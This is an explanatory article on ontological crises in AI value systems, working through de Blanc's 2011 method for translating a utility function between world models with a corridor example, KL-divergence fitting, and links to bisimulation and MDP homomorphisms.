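# Carrying a utility function to a new world model by mapping new states onto old ones

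## Why would an agent need a map between two world models?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to the states of one world model and it adopts a new model on which that goal has no defined value. The term comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which also proposes a repair. The agent looks for a rule, called a translation map or bridge function, that gives each state of the new model a counterpart in the old one. It then values each new state as it used to value the counterpart. Choosing the map is harder than applying it, which takes a line of arithmetic.

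### States, actions and utilities

De Blanc's small test case illustrates all the basic definitions. A robot believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. The square it occupies is the *state* of the world. Its *actions* are a step left and a step right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The robot has no direct access to its state, but receives one of three *observations*: left end, right end, or neither.

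A *world model*, or ontology, is the set of states the agent thinks the world can be in, together with rules for how actions change the state and what the agent observes in each state. Either rule may involve chance. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), represents the model as a pair (p, T), where p links states to observations and T(z′ | z, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state z to state z′.

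The robot's goal is to stand at the right end. A *utility function* U expresses this goal by giving higher numbers to states the robot prefers. Here U(4) = 1, and U = 0 on the other three squares. Since the robot may not know which square it is on, it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. It then ranks actions by *expected utility*, the sum over possible results of probability times utility. Suppose it sees neither end and considers squares 2 and 3 equally likely. A step right puts it on square 3 or 4 with equal chance, for an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. A step left puts it on square 1 or 2, for an expected utility of 0, so it steps right.

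Goals are usually represented as utility functions because of a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine states. Suppose an agent's preferences between lotteries, or gambles with known odds, are complete and transitive, do not jump at small changes in the odds, and do not change when the same third gamble is mixed equally into both options. The agent then ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit. Levine keeps the world model fixed while beliefs change within it, and notes that this is a simplification. Real agents also revise the model itself, and an ontological crisis begins with such a revision.

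### A goal without its terms

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a set temperature. Each state of its model lists atoms and their movements. The agent's utility function, U, depends on the temperature, which depends on how the atoms move. The agent then switches to a quantum model because it predicts better. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may not refer to them at all, so U can't be computed from the new model's states. The agent can now predict the effect of opening a valve more accurately, but it has no way to tell whether that effect is good.

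Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the same fault as a software bug. A household robot collects spare change, and its utility function takes as input a list of everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster upgrades the robot's world model to particle physics. The function then receives an input outside its domain and throws an error, which crashes the robot.

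There are ways to avoid the crisis without translating anything, but each has a drawback. A designer could forbid the agent to leave its first model, though de Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. It might also behave strangely. The LessWrong wiki article *Ontology identification* describes an agent that wants diamond and can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it adopts the simplest hypothesis it can still consider, that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the output. It then pursues diamonds in the supposed world outside the computer.

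The designer could instead write a new utility function by hand for each new model. This requires understanding the model, and builders may not understand a model that their agent has learned from experience. A goal about the agent's own perceptions would still apply after any change of model, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. Dai suggests that people mostly keep their everyday model and add rules of thumb that use the new physics when needed, but doubts that this would extend to a future of copied and merged minds.

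De Blanc therefore wants an automatic procedure. The programmer would write one utility function for one model they understand, and the procedure would carry it to every other model the agent might adopt, ideally before anyone switches the agent on.

### Composing the old utility with a map

Write O₀ for the set of old states and O₁ for the set of new ones. The old utility function takes old states to numbers, U: O₀ → ℝ. A translation map takes new states to old states, φ: O₁ → O₀. Apply one after the other and the result takes new states to numbers:

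(U∘φ)(y) = U(φ(y)) for each new state y.

This is the translated utility, and an agent that has it can plan again.

The map φ takes states of the new model, O₁, to states of the old model, O₀. An agent that plans with the new model has to evaluate new states, but its utility function U accepts only old ones, so the agent must translate each new state before applying U. The result, U∘φ, is a utility function on O₁, which mathematicians call the *pullback* of U along φ. The direction of φ often confuses people because the utility function is carried forward from O₀ to O₁ while φ maps states back. The LessWrong entry on ontological crises describes de Blanc's proposal as a method to map old ontologies into new ones, and Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks how to map the ontology of the goals onto the ontology of the model. Both phrasings are natural,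 but they run opposite to φ.

Suppose the agent had only a map the other way, ψ: O₀ → O₁. To value a new state y, it would search for an old state x with ψ(x) = y and use U(x). There may be no such x. If the corridor turns out to have five squares, the four old squares can map to at most four of them, so at least one new square gets no value. There may also be several such x with different utilities. If ψ maps old squares 3 and 4 to the same new square, that square gets both 0 and 1. Neither problem can occur with φ, because it maps every new state to exactly one old state, and any number of new states may share the same old state. A map like ψ is the right one for carrying over beliefs, since it turns a probability distribution over old states into one over new states. De Blanc fits a map in each direction but uses only φ to carry over the utility function.

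### The corridor, twice

Suppose the robot now learns that the corridor has five squares. An ordinary map must send at least two of them to the same old square. For example, it could send new squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to old squares 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

De Blanc's φ is instead a stochastic map: its output is a probability distribution over old states. Writing φ(x | y) for the probability it gives to old state x when the new state is y, the translated utility becomes an average,

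(U∘φ)(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) U(x).

φ is a matrix with four rows and five columns, and each column is a probability distribution. Multiplying the row of four old utilities by φ gives the translated utility. The best φ that de Blanc's program found matches new squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 with old squares 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, and splits new square 3 between old square 2 (probability 0.503) and old square 3 (probability 0.496). These two probabilities don't sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

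De Blanc's goal is too coarse for the middle square to make a difference, so the table also includes a graded goal, V, which assigns the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the old squares from left to right.

| New square | Ordinary map: old square | U∘φ | V∘φ | Stochastic map: old square | U∘φ | V∘φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 or 3, about evenly | 0 | 1.495 |
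| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The entry 1.495 is 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2. Under U, the two maps agree everywhere, and the robot heads for the right end, as de Blanc thought it should. Under V, the ordinary map makes squares 2 and 3 equally good, so moving between them gains nothing. Under the stochastic map, every step to the right gains something, though the steps into and out of the middle square gain about half as much as the other two.

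The robot then plans as before. If it sees neither end and thinks squares 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, a step right has an expected utility of 1/3 under U∘φ. Every prediction in that sum comes from the five-square model, and the robot uses the old model only to score the outcomes.

Averaging assumes that standing on the middle square is exactly as good as a coin toss between two old squares, even though a robot there may have no doubt about where it is. The corridor example doesn't show whether a designer would accept that assumption. At least the ranking of plans doesn't depend on the utility function's scale and zero point, which are arbitrary. Replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes the translated utility to a(U∘φ) + b, because each column of φ sums to 1.

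### Existence, uniqueness and what anyone wanted

Three questions about such maps are easy to run together.

One question is whether any map preserves the structure of the models. The strict standard is an exact map, or homomorphism, in which acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting, and the observations match. The corridor has no exact map. The new left end must map to the old left end because the observations must match. Three steps right from there, the robot is at a wall in the old model, but in the new model it is at square 4, where it sees no wall. Both maps in the table are therefore approximate, which raises the further question of how large their errors are.

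More than one map may be suitable. The ordinary map above sends the middle square to old square 2. Sending it to old square 3 instead would give the mirror image of that map, and any measure of fit that treats left and right alike would score the two equally. The choice makes no difference under U, but under V it changes the value of the middle square from 1 to 2. One commenter on Dai's post expected many possibilities to remain even after requiring that the robot still gather change in the surroundings it was built for, and doubted that further requirements would ever lead to a single answer.

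Even a unique and exact map would not settle whether the agent, or its designer, should want the translated utility. De Blanc allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the robot might stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. That square is three steps from the left wall, as the old goal square was. The four numbers in U do not record whether the designer cared about the right wall or about the distance from the left one.

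The wiki article on ontology identification gives a sharper example. Its agent counts any carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms as diamond, then discovers neutrons. The agent must now decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. A map faithful to the old chemistry would presumably send both kinds to "carbon", so the agent would value them alike. The article treats the choice as a question of value, like how much chimpanzees should matter to someone who has always cared about persons, and it is hard to see what fact about the structure of the two models could answer it.

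### From 2011 to the present

De Blanc wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and credits conversations with Roko Mijic in 2009. De Blanc meant the paper to open the subject, and describes its method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models, and intractable for large ones. Discussion on LessWrong began in May 2011 with a thread titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, where one reader thought specific algorithms were premature with so many philosophical problems unsolved, and another asked what justified the paper's measure of fit. Later that year, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a utility function containing specifications that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. The paper assumes the matching algorithm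 and acknowledges that a match may fail. Dai's post extended the question to human values in 2012, and in 2013 a critic of de Blanc's paper objected that the composed utility, though well defined, is probably not the one the robot would really want. In 2015, Soares called de Blanc's paper a preliminary examination of a problem that remained open. Later formal work mostly concerns single quantities instead of whole states. One such quantity is a latent variable, which explains the observations without being one of them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a latent variable in one model must be a function of the latent variables in another model that predicts the same observations. One of their standard examples is the temperature of a gas. In September 2026, Levine describes that result as a first answer, and also lists Eisenstat's *condensation*,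 which approaches the same question from probability theory.

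## How did the first formal proposal build the map?

De Blanc treats choosing a map as an optimisation problem. A program takes two models, written as tables of probabilities, and searches for the map between their states that makes each model behave as much like the other as possible. The program is not told what any state means or which old state a new one should resemble.

### Models as matrices

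The method works on what de Blanc calls *finite state models*, which are world models with finitely many states, like the corridor's. At each time step the agent acts, then the state changes, and then the agent receives an observation from the new state. All models share one list of actions and one list of observations, which de Blanc regards as fixed properties of the agent's body. The corridor robot, for example, has two motor commands and three sensor readings whatever it believes about the corridor.

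A model with n states, m actions and s observations then comes down to m + 1 matrices. Each action a has an n × n transition matrix Tᵃ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a takes state j to state i. One s × n matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, so the four-square corridor consists of two 4 × 4 transition matrices, one for "left" and one for "right", and this observation matrix A₀:

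| Observation | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Matrix multiplication combines the steps. If the column b holds the robot's belief about which old square it is on, T₀ᵃb is its belief after action a, and A₀T₀ᵃb is what it then expects to see. The stochastic map φ is also a matrix, so it can be multiplied with the others.

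### What the map should respect

De Blanc asks three things of φ:

1. Only the structure of the two models should determine it. The labels on the states are irrelevant.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling of states turns one into the other, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

Ignoring labels makes sense for an agent that learns its own models, because the states of a learned model have no useful names. But it also means that a designer's intentions can influence φ only through the transition and observation probabilities. If the designer thought of square 4 as "next to the charger" and the charger appears in neither T nor A, it can't affect φ.

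The demand about isomorphic models matters as the limiting case of the demand about nearly isomorphic ones. By itself it seems to have no use, as de Blanc admits, because an agent has no reason to switch to a relabelled copy of the model it already has. De Blanc defends the demand about near-isomorphism in one sentence, arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other. This argument is weak because two successful models must agree closely in what they predict, but their states may still be organised quite differently. For example, a classical and a quantum model of a warm gas predict nearly the same thermometer readings, yet de Blanc's own example of an ontological crisis depends on the quantum model having no clearly defined atoms.

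### Each model simulates the other

An isomorphism can be inverted, so de Blanc fits a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones, alongside φ. The paper "fancifully" calls this map φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse. In the corridor it can't be, because five squares can't all be recovered after being mapped onto four.

With φ and φ⁻¹, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. To predict a step right in the five-square corridor using only the four-square model, one translates the starting square into old squares with φ, applies the old rule for "right", and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form, applied from right to left, this prediction is φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ, which should be close to T₁ᵃ. In the other direction, φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ᵃ. De Blanc takes this idea from *bisimulation*, a computer science term for a relation between two systems that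 can match each other's moves step by step. Observations don't need to be translated back, because the models share them. The old model's forecast of what the robot will see, A₀φ, should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

"Close" needs a number, and de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

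*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* explains the quantity through codes. An efficient code gives likely events short strings. For events with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the strings 0, 10 and 11 take 1.2 binary digits on average. Someone who mistook the second event for the likely one would give it the single digit and use 1.9 digits on average. KL divergence is the extra average length, for ideal codes, from designing the code for Q when events follow P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 binary digits.

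In the corridor every true outcome is certain, so the formula shrinks to −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to what actually happens. A perfect forecast costs 0, an even bet costs 0.69, and a forecast that rules out the truth costs infinitely much. For whole matrices de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, so every state counts equally, including any that the agent would hardly ever visit. The program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

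Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper prints the two observation terms as D(A₁ ‖ φ⁻¹A₀φ) and D(A₀ ‖ φA₁φ⁻¹), but those matrices can't be multiplied. In the corridor, φ⁻¹ has four columns, one for each old square, while A₀φ has three rows, one for each observation. The formula above instead follows the paper's prose, which gives the comparison de Blanc evidently intended.

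This objective meets the first two demands. Renumbering the states only reorders the terms of the sum. If the models are isomorphic, the isomorphism and its inverse make every term zero, which is the minimum because KL divergence is never negative, though other pairs may also reach it. For nearly isomorphic models, the paper gives only the corridor example and no proof.

### The corridor test

De Blanc's program minimises the objective by hill-climbing. In general, such a search starts somewhere, tries small changes, keeps those that improve the score, and stops when it finds no more. It may stop at a *local optimum*, which beats its neighbours but not necessarily everything else. That is a real danger here. If φ⁻¹ stays fixed, the objective is a convex function of φ, a bowl with no false bottoms, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. When both vary at once, the bowl shape is lost.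 Starting from random values, the program found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result of 10 runs. That result is the φ described in the previous section, given here in full with the translated utility in the last row:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
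| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U∘φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The companion φ⁻¹ is more spread out:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

De Blanc gives no score for this result, but the printed matrices are enough to compute one. With the observation terms taken from the prose, the total is about 6.9 nats. A pair of maps that ignored their input and spread probability evenly would score about 36. The corridor has no exact map, so no pair of maps brings the total to zero. But the search seems to have stopped slightly early. The 0.014 in the second column of φ⁻¹ maps a little of old square 2 to the new left end, where the robot would see a wall. Moving that 0.014 to the middle square lowers the total by about 0.07 nats.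 This correction is tiny and does not change the translated goal, but ten runs of a rough search are weak evidence that no better map exists.

The middle square splits evenly because of the logarithm. Suppose a share p of it maps to old square 2. A step left from the middle square should lead to new square 2. The share on old square 2 steps to old square 1, which φ⁻¹ translates as the new left end, so only the remaining 1 − p can reach new square 2. A step right should lead to new square 4, which only the share p can reach. The total error of the two forecasts is −ln p − ln(1 − p) plus a constant, which is smallest at p = ½ and infinite if the whole square maps to either side. The simulations in the other direction don't favour either side by much.

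### Poor forecasts and a correct goal

How well does the old model, seen through these maps, predict the new corridor? The table gives its forecasts for a step right.

| Start | True result | Probability on true result | Cost in nats | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | New 2 | 0.715 | 0.34 | 0.270 on new 3 |
| New 2 | New 3 | 0.283 | 1.26 | 0.715 on new 4 |
| New 3 | New 4 | 0.360 | 1.02 | 0.496 on new 5 |
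| New 4 | New 5 | 1 | 0 | none |
| New 5 | New 5 | 1 | 0 | none |

From the left end, φ maps new square 1 to old square 1, a step right leads to old square 2, and φ⁻¹ spreads that over the first three new squares, with 0.715 on the correct one. The forecast is worse from the middle square, which φ splits about evenly between old squares 2 and 3. After a step right, the robot is about evenly split between old squares 3 and 4. φ⁻¹ maps old square 4 to the far end of the new corridor, which therefore gets a probability of 0.50, against 0.36 for the square the robot would actually reach. The forecast overshoots even more from new square 2. This happens because the forecast moves the robot through the old corridor, which is one square shorter, so the robot reaches the far wall too soon.

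The new model imitates the old one more accurately than the reverse. Its eight forecasts have a total error of about 1.6 nats, or 0.2 each, whereas the ten forecasts in the other direction have a total error of about 5.3 nats.

De Blanc remarks that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to identity matrices, so mapping to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is fair for φφ⁻¹, which starts from an old square and has diagonal entries of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. (The 0.137 printed in its top row must be a misprint, because it would make that column add up to 1.136, and multiplying the matrices gives 0.001.) The remark overstates how close φ⁻¹φ is to an identity matrix. A robot that starts on the new middle square returns to it with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end up on either one of the neighbouring squares. Some loss is unavoidable because the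 old model has only four states, so the chance of returning to the starting square, averaged over the new model's five squares, can't exceed 4/5, and here it is about 0.74.

The goal carried over intact despite these poor forecasts, partly because the robot never uses them to plan. It predicts with the five-square model, so it doesn't use φ⁻¹ or any of the translated dynamics once the program has fitted φ.

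The other reason is that the goal square has its own observation. The old utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1), the same as the "right end" row of A₀. The translated utility U∘φ is therefore the "right end" row of A₀φ, and the objective compares A₀φ with A₁, where that row is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). If φ gave new square 5 less than full probability on old square 4, or gave any other new square some probability on old square 4, the observation term would penalize it. The transition matrices have little effect on this result. The observation term would similarly protect any utility function that depends only on what the robot sees in a state.

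This makes the corridor an easy test. A robot that valued seeing the right end, the kind of goal de Blanc rejects as a proxy, would have behaved identically in both corridors. If the goal had been old square 3, which looks just like old square 2, its translated utility would be the "old 3" row of φ, which is 1 on new square 4 and 0.496 on the middle square. Old square 3 was one step from the right wall, like new square 4, and two steps from the left wall, like the middle square. The map gives the first match about twice the weight of the second, and de Blanc's test doesn't show whether it should.

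### Stated limits

De Blanc warns that the method is intractable for large models. Even the corridor needs 31 free numbers for the two maps, given that each column must sum to 1. A model of 30 on–off switches has about a billion states, and a map between two such models has about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc also imagines that in practice an agent would spread its belief over many possible models, perhaps a whole family described by a few parameters, and the program would have to translate the goal into each of them. The paper leaves open how to find maps efficiently between large models with internal structure, such as separate switches, and how to treat continuous models. So the method doesn't yet apply to the move from classical to quantum physics that motivates it.

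Both models must also share the same lists of actions and observations. If an engineer gives the robot a camera that can tell the middle squares apart, A₁ gains rows that A₀φ doesn't have, and the observation terms are undefined until someone specifies how old readings relate to new ones. The time steps must match as well. If a new model of the same corridor updates twice as often, the robot covers half a square per step. Two new steps then correspond to one old step, but the objective always compares one new step with one old step.

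De Blanc also suggests a way to avoid switching models. A programmer could write one large model that contains all the possibilities, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. This would remove the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. The difficulty would then be how to generalise, and the paper gives no rule for that.

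### Two early objections

According to LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page, the user jimrandomh opened the forum's thread about the paper on 21 May 2011, and it drew two comments. Both were critical.

One commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* accepted the basic idea of looking for isomorphisms and minimising differences, but found much of the paper unmotivated, especially its use of the KL divergence. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, since D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) generally differ, and the commenter wondered whether an agent using it would behave erratically as it changed ontologies.

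The asymmetry of KL divergence is easier to defend than the choice of KL divergence as the measure. It treats its two arguments differently because one is the truth and the other a forecast. De Blanc explicitly counts a model's own matrices as true and anything computed through φ or φ⁻¹ as the approximation. The objective is still symmetric between the models, since exchanging O₀ with O₁ and φ with φ⁻¹ only reorders its four terms. It is a little odd that half of these terms treat as true a model the agent has just rejected, but φ has to be faithful to the old model because the agent's goal is defined in it.

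Stochastic maps can cause something like the erratic behaviour, whatever the measure of fit. The graded goal from the previous section is worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four old squares. Translating it to the new model with φ and back with φ⁻¹ changes those values to 0, 1.12, 1.85 and 3. An agent that kept changing models and translating its latest utility function each time would gradually blur its goal. It can avoid this by always translating from the original utility function, as de Blanc's plan specifies.

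In the corridor example, the value of the middle square depends on the choice of KL to measure error. Another common measure is the probability that a forecast places on wrong squares. If the program used that instead, with φ⁻¹ as printed, every way of dividing the middle square between old squares 2 and 3 would score the same, because any gain on the step left would be offset by an equal loss on the step right. Under the graded goal, the middle square could then be worth anything from 1 to 2. De Blanc's method gives about 1.5 because of the shape of the logarithm in KL, and the paper gives no argument that a logarithm should determine how much the robot values that square.

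The other commenter argued that choosing an ontology and moving between ontologies raise so many hard philosophical problems that a search for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". The commenter also wondered whether de Blanc meant the algorithm seriously or only as a teaching device.

De Blanc partly concedes the point, listing philosophical problems that the algorithm does not address, including how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, was just as unsure how to translate human values into the terms of physics, but was more hopeful. Dai suggested that if many ethical puzzles are cases of one problem, some "generic algorithm" for moving from any ontology to another might solve them together. Dai also thought that such a scheme would have to be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike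 moral arbitrariness, and that there may be no such scheme. De Blanc's objective does not meet that standard, since changing the measure of error can change the robot's goals.

Even so, it was worth writing the algorithm down before the philosophy was settled. With explicit matrices, anyone can work out in a page of arithmetic that the method depends on KL divergence and that a goal the robot can see is an especially easy case. A verbal proposal to "map the new states onto the old ones" would have hidden both facts.

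## When does an exact map exist?

De Blanc's program returns a map for any two models, however badly they match. A map is exact only if it passes a yes-or-no test, which needs no search or measure of error. The test is so strict that an agent whose old model kept making wrong predictions will usually have no exact map.

### Acting and translating in either order

Suppose neither model involves chance. Write δ₁(y, a) for the state that follows new state y after action a, and obs₁(y) for what the agent observes in y, with δ₀ and obs₀ for the old model. An ordinary map φ is exact if, for every new state y and every action a,

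φ(δ₁(y, a)) = δ₀(φ(y), a) and obs₁(y) = obs₀(φ(y)).

In the transition condition, the left side acts first and the right side translates first. For models with chance, the conditions become matrix equations:

φT₁ᵃ = T₀ᵃφ for every action a, and A₀φ = A₁.

If φ is an ordinary map, the transition equation requires that, after action a in new state y, the probabilities of all new states that φ maps to x add up to T₀ᵃ(x | φ(y)). This is the old model's probability of reaching x after action a in φ(y).

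An exact map exists if the new model differs from the old one only by a hidden coin. Suppose the robot learns that its corridor has four squares after all, but that its casing contains a coin. The coin is tossed at every step, and no sensor can detect it. The new model has eight states, one for each combination of square and face, and the map that ignores the coin is exact. For example, a step right from (2, heads) leads to (3, heads) or (3, tails) with probability ½ each. Both states map to old square 3, and their probabilities add up to 1, which is the probability the old model gives to square 3. The same map would still be exact if the coin never moved, because the coin affects neither the robot's movements nor its observations.

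De Blanc's objective can give an exact map a poor score. It also measures how well the old model predicts the new one through φ⁻¹, and the old model can't predict a coin it doesn't contain. This adds no penalty if the coin is tossed at every step, since a 50/50 forecast is then correct. If the coin never moves, the 16 forecasts (eight states, two actions) add an average penalty of at least 0.69 nats each, or 11.1 in total. De Blanc's maps for the five-square corridor score better, at about 6.9, even though the corridor has no exact map.

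### Lumping, bisimulation and homomorphism

Other fields arrived at the same condition while trying to shrink one large model, not to connect two.

A *Markov chain* is a model without actions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Suppose we give each state a colour. The chain is *lumpable* under this colouring if any two states of the same colour have the same probability of moving to any given colour. The colours then form a Markov chain themselves. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* applies this requirement to each action separately. An exact ordinary map is a colouring that uses the old states as colours, meets this requirement for every action, and preserves observations.

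*Bisimulation* describes the same grouping by comparing pairs of states. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same observations and if every action carries them to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. According to Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, Milner and Park introduced the idea around 1980 for systems without chance, and Larsen and Skou later extended it to probabilities. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove that for world models with actions and observations, a map onto a smaller model satisfies the exactness conditions if and only if the groups of states it merges form a bisimulation.

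Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, use the algebraic term *homomorphism* for maps between Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models where the agent can see the state and receives a numerical reward for each action. Their maps can also relabel actions, differently in each state if necessary. In their example, an agent walks on a grid symmetric about a diagonal through the goal. Going east from one cell has the same effect as going north from its mirror image, so the map merges the two cells and treats "east" in one as "north" in the other.

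Wolfe and Barto (2006) give a smaller case in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*. A binary counter accepts the commands "add 1" and "subtract 1", and only its third-lowest bit matters. That bit depends on the count modulo 8, so there are eight states. At 0, only subtracting changes the bit, and at 3, only adding does. A map that swaps the two commands can therefore merge 0 with 3, and likewise 1 with 2, 4 with 7 and 5 with 6, which leaves four states. Without relabelling the commands, all eight stay distinct. Bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it misses even simple symmetries like this one, as *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) also observes. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* that when the actions keep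 their labels, the transition condition for homomorphisms reduces to the one for bisimulation.

Relabelling actions matters in an ontological crisis when the agent learns something about its own body. Suppose the robot finds that its motor wires are crossed, so that the command "left" moves it right, but the corridor is otherwise as it believed. A map that sends each square to itself is not exact under the strict definition, but it becomes exact if it also sends the new "left" to the old "right" and vice versa. De Blanc's method compares each command only with itself, so it can't find this map.

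### Reward on one side only

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the large and small MDPs both come with rewards, and an exact map has to match them. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual requirement that state–action pairs merged by the map have identical rewards and identical combined transition probabilities. Mismatched rewards can therefore rule out a proposed map. An agent in an ontological crisis can't check a map this way, because its new model doesn't yet have utilities to compare with the old ones.

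In an ontological crisis, only the old model starts with utilities. The new model's utilities are computed as U∘φ, so they match the old ones for any φ. They would match even if φ sent all five squares of the new corridor to old square 4, which would imply that the robot has already reached its goal. Only the transition and observation conditions rule this map out.

If both models have rewards, their transitions don't even have to match. In *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, Majeed and Hutter (2018) merge state–action pairs that have nearly the same expected discounted future reward. In one of their examples, they reverse the effects of "up" and "down" at a cell of a grid and adjust the rewards to compensate. The cell no longer behaves like its mirror image, but the merged model still yields near-optimal behaviour. An agent in an ontological crisis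 can't use this method because it requires the future utility of the new states, which the agent is still trying to find out.

Some work on MDPs leaves out the reward. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) looks for symmetries in the transitions alone. Wolfe and Barto replace the reward with an output function, such as a robot's location, and require the map to preserve that output. The resulting small model works for every task whose reward depends only on the output. Observations have the role of this output in the definition of an exact map, but a utility function on old states may also distinguish between states that give the same observation.

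### Why the corridor has no exact map

To match the observations, an exact map must send new square 1 to old square 1. Taking three steps right from there means that φ(4) = 4. But the robot sees a wall at square 4 in the old corridor and not in the new one, so no exact map exists.

Using a stochastic map doesn't avoid this. Under the observation condition, the map must assign new square 1 to old square 1 with probability 1. Since steps in the corridor are deterministic, it must also assign each of new squares 2, 3 and 4 to a single old square with probability 1.

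Relabelling "left" and "right" doesn't help either. In the old corridor, three steps lead from the left end to the right end. If an exact map existed and every old action corresponded to some new one, some three steps would also take the robot from one end of the new corridor to the other, but that crossing takes four.

### A mechanical test

The corridor proof depends on spotting a state whose counterpart is certain, but a procedure called *partition refinement* does not require this. It pools the states of both models and groups them by what the agent observes in them. Whenever members of a group have different probabilities of moving to some group under some action, it splits them by those probabilities. It stops when no group needs splitting, which must happen eventually because there can't be more groups than states. Two states end up in the same group exactly when they are bisimilar.

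For the two corridors, it takes three rounds:

| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | {old 1, new 1}, {old 2, old 3, new 2, new 3, new 4}, {old 4, new 5} |
| 1 | {old 1, new 1}, {old 2, new 2}, {new 3}, {old 3, new 4}, {old 4, new 5} |
| 2 | {old 1, new 1}, {old 2}, {new 2}, {new 3}, {old 3}, {new 4}, {old 4, new 5} |
| 3 | all nine states separate |

In round 1, old 2 and new 2 belong together because one step left takes the robot to the left end. Old 3 and new 4 are both one step from the right end. New 3 is next to neither end, so it is alone in its group and can have no old counterpart. The mismatch then spreads outwards until even the two left ends are in different groups. A robot can tell them apart by taking three steps right and checking for a wall.

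With the hidden coin, the procedure stops at four groups. Each contains one old square and the two new states that share its position, so sending each new state to the old square in its group gives the exact map. In general, when no two old states share a final group, an exact ordinary map exists if and only if every new state shares a group with an old one.

The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* likewise gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two MDPs are equivalent. It also shows that finding the smallest model within a given error of an MDP is NP-hard, so no fast method is known. Polynomial time is still far too slow for a model with 30 on–off switches, which has about a billion states. Ravindran and Barto describe a shortcut for models built from separate variables.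 It keeps the variables that influence the reward, then whatever influences those, and drops the rest. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of variables instead of the number of states.

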